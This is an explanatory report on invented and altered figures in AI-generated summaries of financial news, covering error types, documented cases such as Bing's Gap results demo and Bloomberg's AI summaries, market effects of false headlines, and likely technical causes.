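# Invented and Altered Figures in AI Summaries of Financial and Economic News

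## What counts as a quantity hallucination?

A quantity hallucination is a figure in a machine-written summary that the original text neither states nor supports. It can be a sum of money, a percentage, a date or a count, such as the number of jobs or shares. The term comes from research on automatic summarisation, the use of computers to shorten texts. The problem matters particularly for business and economic news, where the figures are often the main news. Someone who reads "revenue of £2.6bn" in a summary cannot tell from the sentence whether the article gave that amount, a different amount or none at all.

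The *source* is the article or document being summarized. An *extractive* summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an *abstractive* summary restates the content in new words. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) usually write abstractive summaries, so they have to write out each figure anew. Copying is safer, but it can still mislead. For example, if a source reads "Profit was £200m. It had been £250m a year earlier", and an extractive summary keeps only the second sentence and puts it after one about revenue, the figure is copied correctly but readers will think it refers to revenue.

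Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) named the problem in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They sort quantities into seven types: dates, times, percentages, monetary values, measurements, ordinals ("third") and cardinal numbers ("1,200"). They focused on quantities partly because a reader may well miss a wrong one unless it is wildly out. Quantities are also easier for a program such as HERMAN, the checker they built, to handle, because writers often refer back to a person as "she" or "the minister" but rarely do the same with a number. Their examples came from general BBC news. White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, linked the problem to finance and economics in experiments on how well summarisation models represent numbers internally.

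Some researchers use "hallucination" to mean text that is false about the world, while others use it to mean text that departs from the input. *FaithBench* (2024), a test collection of model-written summaries, uses the input-based sense and gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) also uses the input-based sense. It defines a hallucination as any span of words that the input document does not support, but exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. The exemption for inferences is important for figures because many can be calculated from others. A *supported figure* is therefore one that the source states, or that follows from what the source states,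 with the same meaning.

### Six ways to get a figure wrong

Take an invented food company whose half-year results produce this invented news item:

> Half-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn, from £2.5bn a year earlier. The operating margin fell from 8.5% to 8.2%. The company will cut 1,200 jobs and expects yearly savings of £45m.

Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. A summary of these three sentences could go wrong in at least six ways.

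| Kind of error | Faulty summary line | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | "The company will cut 1,500 jobs." | 1,200 jobs |
| Wrong magnitude | "It expects to save £450m a year." | £45m a year |
| Wrong currency | "Half-year revenue rose 4% to $2.6bn." | £2.6bn |
| Wrong period | "Full-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn." | Revenue for the half-year |
| Right figure, wrong thing | "The job cuts will cost £45m." | £45m is the yearly saving |
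| Percent for percentage points | "The operating margin fell 0.3%." | A fall of 0.3 percentage points |

The margin's fall from 8.5% to 8.2% can be described correctly in three ways. It fell by 0.3 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. Financial writers often call this 30 basis points, since a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Relative to its starting value, the margin fell by about 3.5% (0.3 ÷ 8.5). "Fell 0.3%" is wrong because it would put the margin at about 8.47%. "Fell 3.5 percentage points" is a larger error, since it would put the margin at 5%.

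Models do make this sort of mistake. One BBC article that Zhao and colleagues used reported that Britain's Insurance Premium Tax would go up from 6% to 9.5%. A model-written summary said car insurance premiums would go up *by* 9.5%. If insurers passed on the full 3.5-point tax rise, a customer's bill would go from 106% to 109.5% of the pre-tax price, an increase of about 3.3%. The 9.5% figure appears in the article, but the summary used it to describe an increase that is nearly three times too large.

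A likely example of the wrong-period error comes from a study of company reports, not news. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write investment memos from official filings. One memo, by the Codex agent, covers the American retailer Home Depot in the last quarter of its 2024 financial year. It gives net sales of $39.7bn, but sales of $52.8bn for building materials, $51.8bn for decor and $48.6bn for hardlines. Each category exceeds the quarterly total, and together they add up to $153.2bn, nearly four times that total, so the memo most likely put full-year category sales under a quarterly heading.

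The same memo lists comparable sales growth (roughly, growth at established stores) as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release reports a 0.8% increase. A false "not disclosed" may mislead an investor as badly as a quantity hallucination, but it falls outside the definition because it contains no figure.

Researchers classify these errors differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found four recurring patterns, labelled time, unit, context and concept. "Unit" covers a figure with the wrong size or sign. "Context" covers a figure from the wrong place in the right document, such as the neighbouring row of a table, and "concept" covers confusing two measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025), which deals with answers to questions about financial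 reports, separates numerical from temporal errors and classes a wrong direction as a "relation" error, as when earnings "decreased" from $32.8m to $35.1m. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which deals with questions about US company filings, uses thirteen types of error in four groups. A summary that had our food company's revenue *falling* 4% to £2.6bn would be a unit error for Luo and colleagues and a relation error in *FRED*. Here it counts as a quantity hallucination, because the 4% no longer means what it meant in the source.

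### Absent from the source, or unsupported by it?

Now suppose the summary reports "operating profit of about £213m". The news item doesn't contain that number, but it is correct, because operating profit is the margin times revenue, and 8.2% of £2.6bn is £213.2m. This is a *derived figure*, one that the source lacks but that a reader can correctly calculate from figures in it.

White describes quantity hallucinations as values that appear in the output but not in the input. Taken literally, this wording would condemn the £213m and let through the claim that the job cuts will cost £45m, since £45m does appear in the source. White offers it in passing, and as a rough description it does well enough, because many hallucinated figures are absent from the source. But absence and lack of support come apart in both directions:

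| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Figure appears in the source** | "Revenue of £2.6bn" | "The job cuts will cost £45m" |
| **Figure absent from the source** | "Operating profit of about £213m" | "1,500 job cuts" |

Only the right-hand column contains quantity hallucinations.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) propose *CHI*, a scoring method for summaries that allows figures to be rounded, converted or derived. If a source gives $1.2bn for the first quarter and $1.3bn for the second, the method accepts $2.5bn for the half-year. It also treats values within 5% of each other as a match, to allow for rounding. That margin seems too generous for financial news. The food company's revenue this year and last year differ by only 4%, so on the numbers alone £2.5bn would pass as a rounding of £2.6bn, and the growth that the story reports would be lost. A stricter test would require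 the source's figure to round to the summary's figure, as £2.58bn rounds to £2.6bn and £2.5bn does not.

Derived figures also inherit the rounding of the figures they are calculated from. A published margin of 8.2% could stand for anything from 8.15% to 8.25%, and revenue of £2.6bn for anything from £2.55bn to £2.65bn, so the true operating profit lies somewhere between about £208m and £219m. "About £213m" is a fair estimate, but an unqualified "£213.2m" implies more precision than the source supports.

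The problem is worse when a summary compares two derived figures. Last year's profit is 8.5% of £2.5bn, or £212.5m, so a summary might state that profit "edged up by £0.7m". The subtraction is correct, but the claim is unsupported. The uncertainty in each profit figure is several times larger than the difference between them, so whether operating profit rose or fell can't be determined from this news item.

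A figure can be true even if the source does not support it. Suppose the summary adds that the job cuts will affect "about a tenth of the workforce". The company does employ 12,000 people, so the statement is true and probably useful, but the source never mentions the size of the workforce. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) similarly divides named entities that a reader cannot infer from the source into factual and non-factual ones.

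Researchers disagree about whether to tolerate true additions. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary and fit both the document and the background facts. A journalist writing a summary would make such additions too. But when human annotators in the Maynez study checked one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, over 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong. The study tested models from 2020, and the share may well be lower for current models, which hold far more factual information. Tolerating added figures still seems unwise, because a headcount that was right when the model was trained can be out of date by the time the story runs, and a reader who has only the source cannot check it.

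Luo and colleagues label a claim *refuted* when the filings directly contradict it and *unverified* when the filings do not settle it, and they count only refuted claims as errors. By that standard, "1,500 job cuts" is an error, while "a tenth of the workforce" is unverified. This report counts both as quantity hallucinations because the source supports neither, so it helps to know whether a study has counted unsupported claims or only refuted ones. Counting only refuted claims can miss serious mistakes. Luo and colleagues note that a memo may present an event from after the reporting period as established fact, and the claim will be labeled only unverified because no sentence in the filings contradicts it.

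### Two outputs from research models

The food company is made up, but the research papers report plenty of real errors. White gives one from Pegasus-XSum, a summarisation model trained on a collection of BBC articles called XSum. In the model's summary, Hong Kong regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) "$5m (£3.2m)" for not monitoring its traders properly.

White lists the output as a hallucination without naming the article behind it. Everything in the output except the size of the fine matches the BBC's *RBS fined £460,000 over illegal emerging market trades*, including the bank, the regulators and the failure to supervise a trader. The BBC gives the fine as HK$6m, or £460,000, and the *Statement of Disciplinary Action* from the regulator, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, confirms a penalty of HK$6,000,000. The model's sterling amount is about seven times too large.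 Its dollar amount is also wrong, whether the "$" means Hong Kong or US dollars. The same BBC article converts another fine of $100m to £60m, and at that rate £460,000 is roughly US$770,000.

This output is plausible because its two wrong amounts agree with each other. At $5m for £3.2m, the implied exchange rate is about $1.56 to the pound, which is believable. A careful reader might take the agreement between the amounts as a sign that somebody had checked them.

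The type of error here depends on whether the source is the published article or the text the model received. In XSum, the opening sentence of each article serves as the *reference summary*, a human-written summary used to train or score a model, and the model receives only the rest of the text. The BBC article gives the amount of the Hong Kong fine only in its headline and opening sentence, so if this is the right article, the model probably never received "HK$6m". The text it received did include two other RBS fines, 391m euros (£320m) and $100m (£60m), in the same format of foreign currency followed by sterling in brackets. The "3.2" resembles the £320m, though that may be coincidence. Neither version of the source supports the model's figure, which contradicts the amount stated in the published article but is an invention if the source is only the text the model received.

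The other case, which concerns a fraud against customers of the British telecoms company TalkTalk, is harder to check. Zhao and colleagues list as a hallucinated quantity a figure in a model-written summary, in which three whistleblowers describe a scam that "conned hundreds of TalkTalk customers out of more than 100,000". The only sum of money in the article extract printed alongside the summary is the 5,000 that one victim lost. The total can't be calculated from one victim's loss, and if hundreds of people had each lost that much, it would be at least a million. However, the extract leaves out parts of the article, and the BBC may have given a total elsewhere, so classifying the figure as a hallucination depends on the paper's own labelling.

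## Which wrong figures have reached readers, and what can they cost?

The RBS and TalkTalk summaries came from research models, and few people outside the field saw them. Two later cases had a much larger audience. In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its search engine Bing, with a built-in chatbot, by having it summarise the quarterly results of the American clothing company Gap. In January 2025 Bloomberg, the financial news agency, began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. The Gap case is much better documented, because anyone can compare Bing's figures with the company's press release. Bing was summarising that release rather than a news story, but reporters would use the same document to write the story.

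### Bing and the Gap results

During the demonstration, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, opened Gap's results for the third quarter of its 2022 financial year and asked Bing for the key takeaways. Bing produced a short, fluent summary. Several days later, Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked it line by line in a blog post, dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), a team at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, made a similar check in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (this is not the Zhao behind HERMAN). The table compares Bing's figures with those Gap Inc. (2022) published. "Adjusted" figures leave out one-off gains and costs.

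| Item | Bing | Gap's press release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04bn, up 2% | $4.04bn, up 2% | Correct |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% | Correct |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% unadjusted) | Misread |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 unadjusted | Correct, if adjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) | Absent from the release |
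| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) | Invented |
| Cash | $1.4bn | $679m | Invented |
| Sales forecast | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Fourth-quarter sales could fall by mid-single digits | Invented, and for a different period |
| Full-year operating margin forecast | About 7% | None | Invented |
| Full-year earnings per share forecast | $1.60 to $1.75 | None | Invented |

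For the gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of the goods, Bing took a real figure from the release and gave it the wrong label. In the next row, the human checker, Brereton, made the mistake. He corrected Bing's 370 basis points to 480 on the grounds that 480 was the adjusted fall, but Gap's release gives 370 as the adjusted fall and 480 as the unadjusted one, so it supports Bing's figure.

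The 5.9% operating margin is harder to classify than either check suggests. Brereton called it "completely made up", and it does not appear in the release, but making only one of Gap's two adjustments produces the same figure. Gap's operating income was $186m, after a $53m write-down on its Yeezy Gap clothing line and an $83m gain from selling a British distribution centre. Adding back the write-down gives $239m, which is 5.9% of Gap's $4.04bn in sales. Gap also subtracted the gain, which left $156m, or 3.9%. Bing described its figure as adjusted for impairment charges (write-downs) and restructuring costs, and did not mention the gain. So the 5.9% may be a derived figure with a misleading label. It may equally be chance, since 5.9 differs from 3.9 by only one digit and Microsoft has not explained the number's source. Either way, a reader would have taken it for Gap's adjusted margin, which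 was two percentage points lower.

No similar calculation explains the $0.42. Bing described it as adjusted for tax impacts, among other things, and Gap did have an unusual tax benefit that quarter. But removing that benefit lowers adjusted earnings per share from $0.71 to $0.38, and unadjusted earnings per share from $0.77 to $0.46.

The forecasts look invented when compared with the release, though Brereton allowed that Bing might have taken them from some other document. As with the RBS fine, some of the wrong numbers are consistent with one another. Four quarters at $0.42 would make $1.68 a year, which is within the range of $1.60 to $1.75. But a quick calculation would have shown that the sales forecast was implausible. Gap's sales in the previous financial year were $16.7bn, so growth of even 10% would mean about $18.4bn, or an average of $4.6bn a quarter. Sales in the quarter that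 Bing had just summarised were $4.04bn.

Mehdi then asked for a table comparing Gap with the sportswear company Lululemon, and the $1.4bn cash figure appeared there. Bing put Lululemon's gross margin at 58.7% (actually 55.9%), its operating margin at 20.7% (19.0%) and its earnings per share at $1.65 ($2.00). Zhao and colleagues counted three wrong figures among the six in each company's column. Brereton found a fourth error in Gap's column, the value of its inventory, but confirmed Lululemon's cash and inventory figures.

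Some of the errors made Gap look stronger and others made it look weaker. Bing reported twice the company's actual cash and understated its adjusted earnings per share by 41%. An investor who values shares at a fixed multiple of earnings would have valued Gap's shares 41% too low, while a lender looking at the cash would have thought the company much safer than it was. Because errors like these run in both directions, a sceptical reader has no simple way to correct for them.

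Microsoft responded that it expected mistakes during the preview period and wanted feedback, Fortune reported. That is reasonable, but the company had a chance to check these numbers, because it chose the examples for the demonstration, which Brereton described as pre-recorded. The model is now nearly four years old, so its errors don't show how often current models make mistakes.

### Bloomberg's bullet points

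Bloomberg's summaries fit the subject more closely because they condense news articles for people who follow markets. They also came from a publisher with a strong interest in accuracy. By late March 2025, Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) ran a Google search and found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication.

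Only a few of these errors are public in any detail, and most do not involve wrong amounts. In one case, Bloomberg was first to report, correctly, that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong date for a broader round of tariffs. Dates count as figures, so this was a quantity hallucination, and it mattered to anyone trading on tariff news. Bloomberg removed another tariff summary because it did not attribute its account of when the tariffs would start. A summary of a story about the sale of steel mills wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing the mill owner's plans. Bloomberg withdrew a further summary for an unspecified "inaccuracy".

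In the clearest case of wrong figures, the New York Times described a summary of a March 2025 article on sustainable funds that gave incorrect figures because it failed to separate actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments, from passive ones, which track an index. This sounds like a "right figure, wrong thing" error, and a program that only checked whether the numbers appeared in the article might well have passed the summary.

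Bloomberg defended its summaries by saying that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards". In the same statement, which Siegler quotes in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*, the company said it published thousands of articles a day. It did not say how many had summaries, though most did. If 2,000 articles a day carried one, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 substandard summaries a day, or about 1,400 over the roughly ten weeks between the launch and the New York Times report.

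That is far more than three dozen. Thirty-six corrections would be 1% of 3,600 summaries, which is less than two days' output at the same rate. Some of the gap may be harmless. Bloomberg's standards presumably cover style and emphasis as well as facts, and a clumsy summary doesn't need a correction. Editors may also have stopped some bad summaries before publication. But part of the gap could be errors that nobody noticed, and we can't tell from the 99% figure how large that part is.

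Bloomberg did not define a failure either, or explain how it measured the rate. At the launch, the company said its subject experts evaluate summaries to improve the model, but it is unclear whether the 99% comes from their evaluations, from a sample or from the share of summaries that nobody complained about. The figure is described as the rate "currently", so the rate may have been worse in the first weeks. An average over all stories can also hide a higher failure rate in one type of story. If company results make up a tenth of the output and all the failures occur there, one results summary in ten is substandard, although the overall rate is still 99%.

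Even a 1% failure rate adds up for a heavy user. If failures are independent, someone who reads 20 summaries a day has an 18% chance of seeing at least one bad one that day, and a 63% chance over a five-day week. Siegler, a technology writer, questions why Bloomberg would display the feature so prominently if it fails even 1% of the time. That seems a little harsh without a comparison to human editors, who also make mistakes in summaries. Bloomberg has not given their failure rate, which might be higher or lower than 1%.

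Bloomberg also said that its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that some of them disagreed, saying they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. If they were right, much of the checking happened after readers had seen the summary. Bloomberg does not seem to have published a newer failure rate or explained what it has changed.

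### Cases from 2026

Well-documented wrong figures are scarce among the newer cases. The leading examples in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes, mostly involve fake authors and undisclosed AI writing. In one, the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation from him. A misquoted politician can complain, and the Mississippi Free Press caught a fake freelancer through an invoice. But a wrong operating margin has no obvious victim to report it, so the scarcity of such errors on these lists is weak evidence that they are rare.

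Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, surveyed its users in 2026, and 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Randall (2026) reports the results under the headline *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, which overstates them. The survey measured what individuals believed rather than what firms had sent, and it included errors that reached only people inside the firm.

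Many of the 62% were guessing, too. Randall writes that 46% of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Read literally, that is 29% of all respondents. Randall may instead mean 46% of all respondents, which would leave 16% who knew of an actual error. The three groups (46%, 16% and the 38% who were confident of no error) would then add up to 100%. The survey covers financial models and presentations as well as text, and the company behind it has a commercial interest in the answer. It is reasonable evidence that professionals worry about undetected errors, but it doesn't reliably measure how many there are.

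AI assistants give readers news figures without a publisher in between. In a BBC study covered by Nieman Lab, 19% of the assistants' answers introduced wrong facts, numbers or dates.

### From a wrong figure to a bad decision

A wrong figure can cost somebody money only if a reader doesn't notice the error. Two cases from February 2023 allow a rough comparison. In the same week as the Bing demonstration, Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astrophysicists quickly pointed out the mistake. Bing made more errors, but they were harder to notice, because few people know Gap's adjusted operating margin and 5.9% is ordinary for a retailer.

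Even people who were looking for errors made some themselves. Brereton swapped the two merchandise margins. Fortune's article on the affair said Bing's sales forecast was for the coming quarter, when Bing had given it for the full year. These small mistakes don't affect the case against Bing. But the people who made them were careful and had the press release to hand, while an ordinary reader doesn't have it open or have a reason to be suspicious.

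A wrong figure can mislead readers who rely on the summary without going on to the article. Bloomberg's case for the feature depends on many readers doing this at least some of the time, because the summaries were meant to help people save time and decide which stories to read in depth. Someone who skips the story leaves with whatever the summary contained, and is unlikely to find out if Bloomberg removes the summary an hour later. Bloomberg has not released numbers on how many readers stop at the summary.

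Professional investors have more reason to check figures, but they use these tools too. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a study by the EU's markets regulator, found that in early 2025 asset managers used generative AI and language-model tools mainly to support human decisions. On that evidence, a person would usually have a chance to catch a wrong figure before it affected an investment. Big funds have gone further since, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Private investors may have nobody to check figures for them. Grice (2026) reports in *AllianzGI chief executive warns of AI 'socialism' as investors lean on chatbots* that the head of one of Europe's largest asset managers has urged investors not to rely too heavily on general chatbots. The warning comes from someone who sells professional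 fund management, and it doesn't include a measured loss.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give investors the same news story with a summary that is either correct or has one altered figure, let them open the full article, and record how many opened it and what they paid for the shares. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI summaries of financial news, so any estimate of the effect on human readers is a guess.

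### What false headlines have done to markets

Trading programs could act on a wrong figure within seconds. Some scan headlines and announcements for words and numbers and place orders faster than a person could read the first sentence. There is strong evidence that false text can move prices, though it comes from headlines that were not written by AI summarisers.

On the morning of April 7, 2025, with shares falling over new American tariffs, a headline spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. It seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview with Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser. An account on the social network X called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with the Bloomberg news agency, helped to spread it, and the business channel CNBC put it on screen. (Semafor's newsletter *Mike not Walter* (2025),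 on how Bloomberg and "Bloomberg" drove markets, takes its title from the confusion of names.) Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3%. It fell back once the White House called the report false, so anyone who bought at the top of the spike and sold on the denial lost money. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

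In an older case, from September 2008, a wrong date led investors to mistake a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company, which had resurfaced online, for news of a second bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the shares lost as much as 76% in a few minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They recovered most of that loss the same day but closed 11.2% down, and they did not return to the level predicted by the researchers' pricing model until the seventh trading session afterwards. A false report can therefore keep a price down for days after it is known to be false.

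These cases seem to carry over only partly to AI summaries. Both headlines were about events that would have changed the value of a whole company or a whole market, and each reached many traders at once. A summary that gives a margin as 5.9% instead of 3.9% is a much smaller shock, and the true figure is usually available at the same moment. A program that trades on company results can read the press release itself, so it would be odd to build one that relied on a news site's bullet points. The risk is probably greater when the news is exclusive, because no press release contradicts the summary. Bloomberg's car tariff story was exclusive, and its summary had a wrong date in it.

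No trading loss has been publicly traced to a wrong figure in an AI summary. The largest sum often cited is the roughly $100bn in market value that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost when its shares fell about 8% after the Bard advertisement. Investors sold because the advertisement's mistake about a telescope made Google's product look weak beside Microsoft's, not because they had believed the mistake. The fall reflected damage to the model maker's reputation, so it is poor evidence of what readers can lose by relying on a wrong figure. The absence of a traced loss is not very reassuring, because tracing one would require somebody to keep a copy of the summary, connect it to a particular trade and publicly admit to having traded on it unchecked.

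Regulators have mostly warned in general terms. FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, says in its 2026 oversight report that the top use of generative AI among its member firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them. It also lists hallucinated client or market data as a risk to decisions. ESMA warned private investors in March 2025 that answers from public AI tools can be inaccurate or out of date. Neither statement quantifies the harm.

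Firms can already measure the time they lose to checking AI output. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before it went to a client. Senior staff, who do much of the reviewing, were less likely to feel that AI had made them more confident in the work (29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors) than the juniors who often produce it (43% of analysts and associates).

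## Why do summarisation models produce figures that the source lacks?

Researchers have proposed several causes, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some of it comes from small summarisation models of around 2020. Most of the evidence on current models comes from tests in which a model answers questions about a document. Answers are easier to score than summaries, but answering questions is a different task from summarising.

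### Training on summaries with figures missing from the article

A summarisation model learns from documents paired with reference summaries. XSum has about 227,000 such pairs, each made by removing the opening sentence of a BBC article and using it as the summary. Journalists often put the main figure in that sentence and don't always repeat it later. Zhao and colleagues, who built the HERMAN checker, found that 55% of XSum's summaries contain at least one quantity, while fewer than 16% of the summaries in its test set have quantity tokens (the words or digits that make up a figure) that also appear in the article. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, about seven in ten summaries with a figure have at least one that the article doesn't give in the same form. The articles will still support some of those figures, because the article says "a dozen" where the summary says "12", or because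 a reader could calculate them.

Training adjusts the model to make each next word of the reference summary more likely, given the article and the words so far. Suppose the reference gives a bank's fine as HK$6m but the amount isn't in the article. The model can then only improve its prediction by using patterns from similar stories, such as that regulators fine banks millions and that the BBC puts sterling in brackets after a foreign currency. Training also penalises the model for leaving the amount out, because the reference includes one. After thousands of such pairs, the model tends to state an amount in this kind of sentence whether or not the source gives one. Once it has written "has been fined $", a number has to come next. The RBS summary with its "$5m (£3.2m)" looks like a product of this training.

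This explanation follows from how training works, and I would expect it to account for many of the errors in XSum models.

 

The natural test is to remove the unsupported examples from the training set and retrain the model. XSum's missing opening sentences can't be the only cause, though, because White also lists a hallucinated number from a version of T5 fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead.

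XSum also has few of the figures that matter most in financial news. Dates appear in 29% of its summaries and plain counts in 25%, but sums of money appear in only 4% (about 9,000 summaries) and percentages in 1% (about 2,300). Current large models learn from far broader collections of text, which their developers mostly keep private. Training would also push them to guess wherever a headline or summary in the data gives a fact that the text below it lacks, but how much this affects them is conjecture.

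### Weak internal representation of numbers

The summarisation models of that period used an encoder to turn the article into vectors (long lists of numbers) and a decoder to write the summary from them. If the vectors for "10.3%" don't preserve its value, the decoder can't reliably reproduce the figure. White tested whether the encoders of eight summarisation models preserved the values of numbers.

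White fed each encoder short strings and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover the value from the encoder's vectors. The encoder was frozen, so only the probe learned. In two of the six tasks, the probe had to convert percentages and basis points to decimals, such as "10.3%" to 0.103 and "15 basis points" to 0.0015. The other four were to recover the size of amounts such as "15.3 billion", recover both ends of a range, add two numbers, and pick the right unit from 173 possibilities. Each run used 10,000 random training examples and 1,000 test examples, and White averaged five runs.

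The table gives some of the errors for values from 0 to 99.9, with the standard deviation across runs. BERT is a general language model that was not trained to summarise, and "random vectors" replaces an encoder's output with a meaningless vector for each token.

| Encoder | Error on percentages | Error on basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 1.63 ± 2.63 |
| BERT (trained) | 5.6 ± 3.0 | 0.31 ± 0.28 |
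| T5 | 11.7 ± 1.6 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| Pegasus-XSum | 9.8 ± 1.0 | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| BART-XSum | 5.3 ± 5.3 | 0.20 ± 0.27 |
| ProphetNet | 4.6 ± 2.3 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |

These errors are useful only for ranking the encoders, because their scale is unclear. If the right answers lie between 0 and 1, a probe that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of about 0.3, so an error of 9.4 can't sensibly be in the same units.

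On percentages, T5 did worse than random vectors, while ProphetNet had the lowest average error. But ProphetNet's lead over BERT is smaller than the variation between runs, and T5 did well on basis points. White concludes that no model was consistently better and that the encoders probably contribute to quantity hallucination.

That seems too strong for this evidence. Random vectors are a tougher baseline than they sound, because each token keeps the same vector throughout and the probe can learn which vector goes with which digit. The 10,000 training examples also included nearly all the test values, since there are only 1,000 one-decimal values between 0 and 99.9. Some of the poor scores may be due to the probe rather than the encoder. On the unit task with larger numbers, two encoders averaged about 44%, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, which suggests that some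 runs were almost perfect and others failed completely.

More importantly, White never checked whether encoders with poor scores produce more wrong figures. ProphetNet might represent percentages best and still hallucinate most. The strings were also synthetic and had no context, whereas an article surrounds each figure with words that show what it measures. The models are small and old, and most current large language models have no separate encoder.

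### Splitting numbers into tokens

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, short chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *IGC* (2025) explains that the tokeniser for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left. So 26000 becomes "260" and "00", while 260000 becomes "260" and "000". Both start with the same token, but its place value depends on how many digits follow it. Other developers, including those of the Qwen models, give every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic in controlled experiments.

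*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls tokenisation the primary structural bottleneck. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025) found that leading models need very long chains of reasoning even for basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens makes this worse. When each number was encoded as a single token, even small models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

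All of this concerns calculation, but most figures in a summary only need copying. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested nine models on maths problems with increasingly large numbers, and counted the copying errors in 100 answers from each model at each size. There were none at the third-largest size, two at the second-largest and seven in 900 answers at the largest. GPT-4o made none. Models do have trouble copying long tables of data exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes this partly to training that minimises the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee a perfect copy of anything long. But a news summary has only a handful of figures, usually short ones such as "£2.6bn".

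Tokenisation therefore probably contributes to bad calculations, but its role in miscopied figures is conjecture. It can hardly explain a summary that turns £45m into £450m, since Llama's tokeniser encodes both "45" and "450" as single tokens.

### Remembered values

Large models have memorised many economic figures. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could give the exact level of the S&P 500 on certain dates and American unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Telling the model to disregard this knowledge did not work. When it was told to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, it was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its training data ended.

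The figures a model reproduces from its training data are often slightly off. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's figures for past GDP growth blended the first published estimate with later revisions, whichever of the two they requested. If such a figure appeared in a summary of an old news story, it would be close enough to the article's figure to look right. With fresh news, the current figure isn't in the training data, so the risk is that the model inserts an older figure, such as last quarter's revenue.

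A model that has memorised a figure won't necessarily use it instead of the source's. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies with very different results. In the first, from 2021, models stuck to their memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the text. In the second, from 2024, models given a fluent passage that contradicted their memory followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the passage.

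How closely a model follows its source also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models passages that either agreed or conflicted with claims the models had already treated as true. The conflict made little difference when the task was to copy out a sentence. When the answer needed some paraphrasing or inference, every model did worse on the conflicting passages, even when instructed to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 percentage points. Summarising involves paraphrase, so the result is worrying, but that drop came from deliberately implausible passages. One attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party, which is much harder to believe than an unexpected profit figure.

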